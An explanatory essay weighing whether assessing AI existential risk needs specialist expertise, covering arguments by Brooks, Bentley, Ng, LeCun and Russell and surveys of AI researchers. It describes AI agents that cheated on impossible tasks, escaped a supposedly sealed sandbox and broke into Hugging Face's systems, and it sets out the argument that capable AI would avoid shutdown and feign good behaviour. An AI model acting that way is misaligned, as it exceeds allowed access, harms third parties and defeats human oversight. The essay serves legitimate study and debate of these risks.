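# Does judging existential risk from AI require specialist expertise?

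## What is the dispute about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs, and many AI researchers, think that chance is high enough to act on. Since about 2014, some computer scientists and policy writers have replied that judging how dangerous AI is takes specialist knowledge, that most of the people raising the alarm lack it, and that their alarm therefore deserves little weight. This is the expertise argument, and it is appealing because few people would let a physicist overrule a cardiologist about a heart. Whether it works for AI depends on exactly what the people raising the alarm are claiming, and on which of several versions of the argument the critic is making.

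### How the case for existential risk goes

The idea is older than most of the technology. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that people should at some stage expect thinking machines "to take control". The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The present-day case has four steps:

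1. Developers build AI systems that are much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The usual word for such a system is superintelligence.
2. The systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.
3. People cannot stop them.
4. Everyone dies, or humanity loses control of its future for good.

No known law of physics rules out superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the subject, points out that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles a second, and that people can copy software but not brains. These are reasons to think superintelligence is possible, but they don't show when it might be built.

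An AI system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and the result can differ from what they wanted. In a small example from mid-2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a supposedly sealed environment. Some of the tasks were impossible without cheating. Some agents cheated, some found a way onto the internet, and the agents then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Even people who fear extinction do not think systems like these could cause it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, told CNN that for now there was "no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher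 Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

The standard answer to why we couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off is that a system pursuing almost any aim will do better if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, and a capable enough system would also see the advantage of behaving well until nobody could stop it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, replies that machines will have no desire to preserve themselves unless someone programs one in. He may well be right about desires, but the argument requires only that staying switched on be a means to some other aim. A better objection would be that future systems won't plan far enough ahead, or pursue anything single-mindedly enough, for such means to matter.

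An existential catastrophe from AI could be sudden or gradual. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, where a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, where a series of disruptions weakens societies until they collapse. It would also be an existential catastrophe if nobody died but people never again got to decide anything important.

All four steps have to happen, so the overall probability is found by multiplying the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. People in the field call the result p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. Multiplication can make two people who disagree mildly about each step look far apart on the overall risk. If one person gives every step 80 percent and another gives every step 40 percent, the first ends up at 41 percent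 and the second at under 3 percent.

The harms AI already causes are a separate subject. Software used in criminal justice can treat racial groups differently, fraudsters use AI to impersonate people, and workers lose jobs to it. Researchers can count the victims of these harms, and they can test a system for bias by running it on cases where the right answer is known. Human extinction has no past cases, so every estimate of it relies on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, which is partly why people argue so much over who is qualified to do that reasoning. A person can also take one kind of harm very seriously and dismiss the other. Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no route from current software to an evil machine and worried more about jobs.

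### Who warned and who objected

The warnings that first prompted the expertise argument came in 2014, and most of the famous people associated with them worked outside AI.

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out the case at book length. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it for the journal *Futures*.
- October 2014: Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was inclined to want regulatory oversight, as CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* recorded.
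- November 2014: the roboticist Rodney Brooks told everyone to relax. The alarm, he wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), came from prominent people "in tech but not AI".
- December 2014: the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.
- 2015 to 2018: Hawking and Musk kept up their warnings into 2015. Ng, Brooks and others answered that people who actually build AI see things differently.
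- May 2023: hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is the thesis, and "it" is superintelligence.
- September 2026: Coxon resigned, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of his account, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

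Some practitioners (people who build, test or research AI for a living) shared the outsiders' concern, so the dispute was never quite between the two groups. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that Hawking raised his concern in 2014 alongside AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Some of the practitioners whom journalists quoted against Hawking were also less than reassuring. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and was betting on a good outcome. But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

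The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* made the old picture much harder to maintain. Its signatories endorsed only the claim that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. AI researcher David Krueger proposed a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree to it. The preamble describes the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks, and gives as one aim making it common knowledge how many experts share that concern.

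According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning; and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The Center's website divided the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as well as a congressman and a climate campaigner.

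A list like this proves that serious specialists are worried but not how many, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined to sign. The statement also gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so two signatories could hold very different views of the danger.

### The expertise argument, premise by premise

Advocates of the argument usually put it in a line or two. Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees have a common thread, Brooks told an interviewer in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017): "they don't work in AI themselves". Musk's expertise is in engineering and not in computer science, wrote Atkinson (2018), and computer scientists who build and study AI "have a completely different view". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, gave a fuller version in an essay for the European Parliament,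 part of Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (the Spanish edition of a collection on whether to fear AI). Laypeople, politicians, philosophers and business people fill the debate with opinions, he complained, while it seldom includes the views of those who understand AI best, the scientists and engineers who spend their days building and testing it. Spelled out, the reasoning is this:

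1. How likely AI is to destroy humanity depends on what AI systems can do, how they work and where the technology is heading.
2. People without specialist knowledge of AI cannot judge those things well.
3. The people raising the alarm lack that knowledge.
4. The people who have it see little danger.
5. Therefore, alarm from people without specialist knowledge deserves little weight.

The first three premises are enough to support the conclusion that outsiders should be ignored, but that conclusion doesn't show that the danger is small. Similarly, when a broken smoke detector goes off, the alarm is no evidence either way about whether there is a fire. To show that the danger is small, the critic also needs premise 4, the claim that specialists see little danger, and needs the specialists to be right.

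Reassurance from non-specialists must be discounted as much as their alarm. Atkinson runs a technology policy think tank, and Steven Pinker is a psychologist. Pinker's blurb, reproduced in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018), praised the Parliament's collection as the work of "real experts". Both men could fairly reply that they are passing on what specialists think. But then their case depends entirely on premise 4 again, and Musk can make the same reply by citing Hinton.

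Premise 3, that people alarmed about AI lack specialist knowledge, is false as a general claim, and was false in 2014. A critic can make the weaker claim that most of them lack it, which may well be true. Premise 1 looks the safest but is incomplete. Boucher, introducing the same collection, wrote that "no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom". He granted engineers a prominent role because they are well placed to judge what is technically possible and where control might fail, but added that understanding how a technology develops in society takes social science.

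Premise 2 is ambiguous. If a member of parliament reads Bostrom's book, thinks it over and puts the chance of extinction this century at 10 percent, a critic might tell her any of the following.

One objection to a non-specialist's judgment of AI risk is that she doesn't understand the subject. Brooks came close to saying this in 2014, when he attributed the whole scare to "fundamental misunderstandings" of progress in AI. If the claim is about all non-specialists, a single outsider who plainly grasps the issues would refute it. We can also check it for a particular person by asking her what she thinks the systems do and seeing whether she gets it wrong.

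Another version of the claim is that an outsider can understand the arguments well enough, but her estimates are less reliable than a practitioner's. Following an argument and judging how far to trust each step are different skills, and practice may help with the second. Examples of well-informed outsiders, however many, don't refute this version, because it is about averages. Testing it requires a record of both groups' predictions, scored against what happened.

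The final possibility is that she should drop her own 10 percent and adopt whatever the specialists believe. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made this kind of appeal to authority in a 2016 article, whose subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" think AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had misread his own survey. Russell had standing to object because he was one of the respondents. Whoever was right about the survey, the member of parliament can't get a number by deferring to specialists if they are split. If most of them come to share her worry, deferring to them means staying worried.

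### Overstated or misframed

"They exaggerate" can also mean two things. Critics who say the danger is overstated think the estimated probability is too high. Critics who say it is misframed think people are worried about the wrong danger, or about the right danger but the wrong cause. A critic can make either complaint without the other. One might accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe but insist that reckless companies, not rebellious machines, will cause it, while another might agree that the danger is a rebellious machine but put the chance at one in a million.

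Ng was questioning how likely the danger is when he said he saw no "realistic path" from current software to an evil machine. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* mostly objects to which dangers people focus on. It argues that debating real challenges is more constructive than steering the public towards hypothetical ones, because the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead. Those unknowns are a fair reason to distrust detailed plans but a poor reason to think the risk is low, since they should also weaken a confident forecast of safety.

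Specialists themselves disagree about which dangers from AI deserve attention. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts an admission by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had just taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were two names for the same thing, but he then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Broadly, AI ethics researchers work on harms such as bias and surveillance, and AI safety researchers work on loss of control. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias, criticised the attention given to machines with a will of their own, especially by people who had invested billions in the companies building them. She is as much a specialist as those she was criticising. The Center for AI Safety said in the press release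 for the 2023 statement that the harms people already suffer also need addressing.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes both complaints in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written the day after Coxon's resignation. He thinks the extinction talk is overstated because agents built on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) could not become superintelligent on their own. He also thinks it misdescribes the cause. He explains that an agent is an ordinary program running a loop: it sends the language model a goal and a description of the current situation, carries out whatever action the model outputs, updates the description and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without incident. Newport worries about the ones that have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few or no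 limits on what they may execute, and days to run unsupervised. He therefore blames a few companies for choosing to build one hazardous kind of program, and thinks they should stop building it.

Newport's account of how such a loop works is a good example of what a specialist can add. But he also says that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and a computer science degree is not much help in judging that claim.

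## Why do some people who build AI say outsiders exaggerate the danger?

People who build AI spend much of their time watching it fail. A system that works in a demonstration can break when a customer does something nobody tried in the laboratory, and outsiders mostly see the demonstration. Rodney Brooks, Peter Bentley, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have all argued, partly from this kind of experience, that the fear of extinction is exaggerated. Stuart Russell, also a practitioner, is one of their bluntest critics. He devoted chapter 6 of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to his sceptical colleagues, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes it at length. Russell wrote that reasonable objections might exist, but "I have yet to see such an objection". That is too harsh, because Brooks and LeCun have at least one good argument between them. But much of the practitioners' case relies on the failures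 of the systems of the day, which are weak evidence about systems nobody has built.

### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded several robot companies. When Musk called for regulation of AI in 2017, Brooks supported his own complaint about people outside the field by telling an audience at MIT that "we know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. A product has to work for strangers every day without an engineer present. The remark is therefore good evidence about when AI will be dependable, but much weaker evidence about when it will be dangerous, because undependable machines can also do harm. For example, an agent that follows its instructions nine times out of ten is a poor product, but it is also a hazard if someone gives it the passwords to a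 company's network.

Brooks also argued that outsiders go wrong by inferring a program's competence from its performance, as they would with a person. If a stranger says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener can safely assume that she also knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and that people don't eat them. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks pointed out that a program able to label the photo that way could not answer questions about either and had no concept of a person. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had earlier used the example of a program that correctly labelled a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy but could have been fooled by a collage of baby parts. He compared predicting runaway AI from such results to seeing a more efficient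 car engine and expecting warp drives.

The inference Brooks attacked is still a bad one, but his examples are out of date. An ordinary chatbot can now answer the Frisbee questions and explain a chess move in words, which the chess programs of 2015 could not do. He warned against concluding from one good performance that a machine has the related skills, but that is no reason to think the machine lacks them. Somebody has to test the machine to find out, and results from 2017 don't carry over to a system built in 2026.

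The chess example has a bigger problem. Brooks observed that a laptop program could outplay any human without knowing that it was playing something called chess, and he meant this as a reason not to be impressed. But the program still wins, and if it can beat a world champion with no humanlike grasp of the game, another program might break into computer networks with no humanlike grasp of what a network is. The case for existential risk requires machines that perform dangerous tasks well enough, which they could do without understanding those tasks as people do.

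Brooks had a different complaint about debates over artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. He compared the people in them to Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone. Newton would have no way of telling what it couldn't do. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it turns lead into gold. Brooks thought that people who knew nothing about how AGI would work likewise set no limits on its powers, so no evidence could ever prove them wrong. This is a fair criticism of anyone who answers every objection by saying that the machine will be cleverer than we can imagine. Brooks himself said in the original blog version of the essay that AGI was of course possible in principle, though perhaps people are not smart enough to build it. In his 2014 essay for Robohub, he had called it a mistake to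 worry about malevolent AI at any time in "the next few hundred years". But he didn't know how such a machine would work either, so he couldn't know that it was centuries away.

Brooks's warning about extrapolation has held up better than the forecast he attached to it. Between 2002 and 2007, the music storage in a $400 iPod rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Trends stop when they hit a physical limit or when nobody needs more. Brooks expected something similar for AI, because he regarded the success of deep learning (training many-layered networks on large amounts of data) as "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years to arrive. That was a defensible guess in 2017, but it turned out to be wrong. Developers kept improving the same family of methods for the next nine years, though that progress could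 still stop. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), drawing on Brooks, quoted the judgment that we are "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Employers still hire programmers and scientists, but that judgment is no longer any reason to think that AI cannot do much of their work.

Brooks's best argument is that machines will become dangerous gradually. He wrote that merely annoying machines will come first, then really grumpy ones, then more intelligent and belligerent ones, all long before there are evil superintelligences. He expects people to have years of experience with each kind and to adjust both the machines and the world around them. The results of 2025 and 2026 don't refute this, and the agents that misbehaved in mid-2026 fit it rather well. But the argument is reassuring only if the early machines misbehave where people can see it and people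 respond by fixing the cause. A career in robotics gives some insight into how machines go wrong, but very little into whether a company racing its competitors will stop to fix them.

Brooks also expected a slow rollout, because hardware stays in use for decades. Factories still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and the US Air Force plans to fly its B-52 bombers, the last of them built in 1962, until at least 2040. This is a strong argument against robots taking every gardening job within twenty years. It applies much less to AI agents, which are software, and Brooks himself remarked that deploying new code costs almost nothing.

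### Bentley's three laws and Häggström's reply

Bentley went further than Brooks. At a European Parliament workshop in October 2017, he argued that AI is good at specific tasks but will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017, *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*). The workshop led to *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (Bentley and colleagues, 2018), a collection the Parliament published. Bentley's essay in it supports his claim with three "laws", which he offered as a simplified summary of decades of research.

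The first law is that intelligence grows only under pressure. A program that reads number plates will never become cleverer, even if it can modify itself, because reading number plates doesn't require it to. To grow a general intelligence, someone would have to set the system ever harder and more varied problems, keep what worked and reward success. Bentley concluded that there will be no runaway AI. But AI companies now do more or less what he described, at enormous expense, when they train agents on large collections of varied tasks. If the first law is true, the companies are applying the pressure under which intelligence grows.

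According to Bentley's second law, intelligence needs the right structure, and every new kind of problem needs a new one. He based this on the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which prove that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but almost all of those problems are patternless noise that nobody will ever need to solve. The problems people care about have a lot of structure in common, so one method can be good at a great many of them. The theorems also apply to human brains, which still solve many kinds of problems. Bentley also said that no AI could use a single method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, steer a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan investments. This was a fair description of the field in 2018. Since then, one type of network, the transformer,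 has become the basis of systems that transcribe speech, describe images, write software and control robots, so recent progress has overtaken this technical premise more clearly than his others.

One could defend the second law by saying that intelligence has many separate parts, so "smarter than a human" means nothing. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued this. Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

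Bentley's third law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing, and the amount of testing can grow exponentially. Suppose a system sorts objects by colour and knows ten colours. It can meet ten kinds of object. If it also distinguishes ten shades, it can meet a hundred kinds, and with a hundred such features the number is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Nobody can run that many tests. Bentley thought this would slow AI down, because engineers know that they must not use an untested system where lives are at stake. But the need for testing limits only how far people can trust a system. It doesn't stop anyone from building one and releasing it after a few months of partial testing, as AI companies do now. In a footnote, Bentley added that researchers don't know why some of their best methods work. Someone who feared AI could use both points to argue that it is dangerous.

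Bentley's remaining reassurances are weaker. He expected AI to evolve alongside people and to fit their needs, as pets have, and noted that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill us. But cats and dogs are much less intelligent than their owners, who control their breeding. He also recalled that Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, predicted in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within ten or fifteen years. Bentley concluded that people are terrible at predicting the future and that even world experts' forecasts are almost always wrong. If so, we shouldn't put much trust in a computer scientist's forecast that AI will *never* be dangerous.

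Russell was astonished to find colleagues claiming, in a report by the AI100 project, that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected tribalism, with researchers closing ranks because they felt attacked.

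Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, was on the same panel as Bentley in 2017 and has an essay in the same collection. In his own essay, Bentley cites Häggström's 2016 book as an example of the belief that an AI might break loose and become superintelligent. According to Boucher and Lawrie, Häggström argued at the workshop that the chances of seriously bad outcomes may be small and are poorly understood, but that such grave outcomes demand attention anyway, and that people entering unknown territory may be making fundamental mistakes.

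Bentley wanted participants in the debate to listen to the people who build AI. Häggström's argument requires no knowledge of how to build it, but does take some skill in reasoning about small and uncertain probabilities, which is closer to a statistician's work than to an engineer's. His argument would fail if the chance of catastrophe were zero, as Bentley's "never" implies. But Bentley's three laws don't establish that, since they show at most that superintelligence is difficult to achieve.

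The practitioner and the statistician were both asked whether optimism about AI is rational. Häggström (2024) later recalled that he had been willing to call optimism rational if it meant a well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties. He has since become more pessimistic. In a lecture in Lund in May 2025, he said he had come to regard the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent question facing humanity, ahead of climate change (Häggström, 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*).

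### Ng on Mars and the missing path

In his best-known remark on the subject, Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He means that even if the problem is real, it is so distant that working on it now is silly. Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act.

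The asteroid example is a good answer to "it's far away" but not to everything Ng might have meant. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, and they know what it is made of. Someone planning in 2015 for crowded Martian cities would have had no idea what the cities would be like, and most of the plans would have been useless. It was reasonable to suspect that early work on AI safety would be mostly useless too. This objection was strongest when there were no capable general systems to study. It has lost most of its force now that researchers can watch real agents pursue tasks and see what they do when they get stuck.

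Ng's second objection has held up better. In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected signatories such as Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see many other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. He said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and would talk to people who might be able to explain the danger to him. This is much more modest than Bentley's position. A leading practitioner's failure to find a mechanism is some evidence against the danger, but it would be stronger evidence if the missing steps were all in machine learning, which Ng knows well. An account of how AI could cause extinction also has to cover weapons, disease, power grids or governments.

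In his letter, Ng borrowed the computer scientist Chris Manning's belief that a large, quiet majority of the AI community doesn't share the fear, though only a count could confirm that. He also borrowed the investor Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies regularly set off panics, and linked to a website that collects examples, including the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. Because the website collects only false alarms, it can't show how often such fears turn out to be wrong. Ng himself noted that this wave of fear also differed from earlier ones in having the support of prominent scientists.

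In September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators, Hinton outlined how AI could end humanity. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks no villain is necessary, because an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton said that such systems currently care mainly about achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not about human well-being. His account gives AI a motive, but it doesn't explain what means an AI would use or why nobody would notice in time, which is what Ng had asked for.

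Some people think Ng's request is unfair because we can't expect to foresee the moves of something cleverer than ourselves. They have a point. A security engineer can be sure that burglars will get into an unguarded warehouse full of televisions without knowing which window they will use. But her confidence comes from many previous burglaries, and AI has never caused an extinction. Without such a record, one of the few things that could persuade a fair-minded sceptic is what security engineers call a threat model, a detailed account of who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. Ng is right to want one, though its absence doesn't show that we are safe.

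### LeCun on engineering

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. He still worked at Meta when he called the safety of superintelligence "a complicated engineering problem" in an interview that TIME published in 2023 as *Yann LeCun*. He compared it to the safety of airliners, which engineers achieved through decades of testing and fine-tuning rather than by working everything out before the first flight. He said it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet might blow up but "real talent and real expertise" to design a reliable one, and he called people who say AI is unsafe naive.

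This argument is unusual for one about expertise because it concerns who can fix the problem. A passenger who could never design a jet engine can still ask whether anyone has tested the one on the wing. In 2023 LeCun said that engineers "haven't even begun to solve" the safety of superintelligence because they didn't yet have a good design for one, and the people he called naive would agree with him about that.

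The magazine's editors noted beside his comparison that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. Those crashes left other people alive to learn from them. An existential catastrophe would not, so trial and error works for AI only if the failures start small. LeCun thinks they will. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building a jet. This is Brooks's argument about order again, with the same strengths and gaps.

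LeCun applied this outlook to the year's rogue-agent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the incidents "totally preventable". The companies had meant to confine the agents in sandboxes (sealed test environments), but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

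Practical experience supports a lot of this. Sandboxes leak for ordinary reasons, competent people can fix them, and better ones would probably have held those agents. But Hinton could cite LeCun's last remark as evidence for his own view, since he is afraid of exactly this, a machine that does what someone asked and disregards everything else. A good sandbox for today's agents also doesn't tell us much about containing a system that finds flaws the sandbox's designers missed. According to Slate Star Codex's summary, Russell argues that a smart enough system kept in a box would still find some way to affect the world. The reviewer adds the simpler argument that if everybody uses AI for everything, keeping it in a box is about as plausible as keeping electricity in one. I don't think this argument depends on superintelligence.

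LeCun's proposal goes beyond sandboxes. He told TIME that developers should hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce any output that breaks them, and that choosing those guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people. Russell thinks fixed objectives are the source of the danger. Even if a powerful machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible without killing anyone or stopping people from switching it off, there will still be some disastrous option that nobody thought to exclude. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and treat instructions as evidence about it. Such a machine would ask when in doubt, and it would let its owner switch it off because it would take the attempt as a sign that it was doing something unwanted. Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of a machine that could learn human preferences in their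 full complexity, and LeCun did not have a working version of his own engineering solution either.

LeCun is also calm because he thinks the industry is building the wrong thing. He told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In 2023 he had called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to intelligent machines, while admitting that their success had surprised him. By the time he spoke in Seoul, he was making an exception for mathematics and software development. 박 reported him saying that in other fields current AI only replays knowledge that humans have accumulated. The exception is large, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and writing software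 is one of the main skills a machine would need to help design its successor, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, the danger could still come from another design, such as the one he is working on. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and choose actions by predicting their consequences. In June 2026, he said such systems could plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). If AMI Labs succeeds, AI may be able to plan far enough ahead to resist shutdown.

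Bengio is alarmed about AI but still believes in an engineering solution. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical fix for the biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". How much to worry in the meantime depends partly on whether companies will wait until such a fix works before building the systems that need it. LeCun opposes calls to slow down and doesn't think companies need to wait.

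## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers to find out whether Ng's quiet majority of unworried researchers exists. Most researchers who answer expect AI to do more good than harm. But at least half of them also put the chance of extinction, or of something comparably bad, at 5 percent or higher, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that specialists see little danger. The surveys have serious weaknesses, though, and people on both sides of the dispute have drawn stronger conclusions from them than the questions support.

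### Etzioni's question about dates

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, sent a survey to 193 of its fellows on Oren Etzioni's behalf. Its only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41 percent) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

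Etzioni inferred from these dates that few experts see a threat. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted anyone who expected superintelligence later than that as unworried. Dafoe and Russell objected that when someone expects superintelligence doesn't show how dangerous they think it is. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the best-known people raising the alarm. Bostrom, who also warned of the danger, thought that the typical dates in expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival.

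In Etzioni's survey, 20 of the 80 fellows answered that superintelligence will never be achieved. This is the only answer that gives much information about danger, since it rules out harm from superintelligence. The other 60 fellows' replies don't show whether they were worried. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have run the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

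Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that had asked about harm. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a questionnaire they gave to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, one of them drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents in that group saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than a forecast of when such AI will arrive, but it combines two very different outcomes, so someone who expected mass unemployment but no deaths could have been part of that majority.

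Etzioni's published response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and said his article had offered some. He added that they still disagreed on many details and that "time will tell". He didn't say why predicting a late date should count as a lack of concern.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

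AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers directly about extinction in a survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the group contacted people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It kept the invitation vague so that the topic wouldn't affect who took part, and it offered $50 after a pilot showed that money raised the response rate substantially. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the working addresses.

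In a general question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column of the table uses the figures in the final journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025.

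| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome (general question) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

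In the survey that made headlines in January 2024, the researchers' median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause either human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Their answers varied widely, and the mean was about three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on researchers thinking there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which leaves out both the possibility of disempowerment and the disagreement among researchers.

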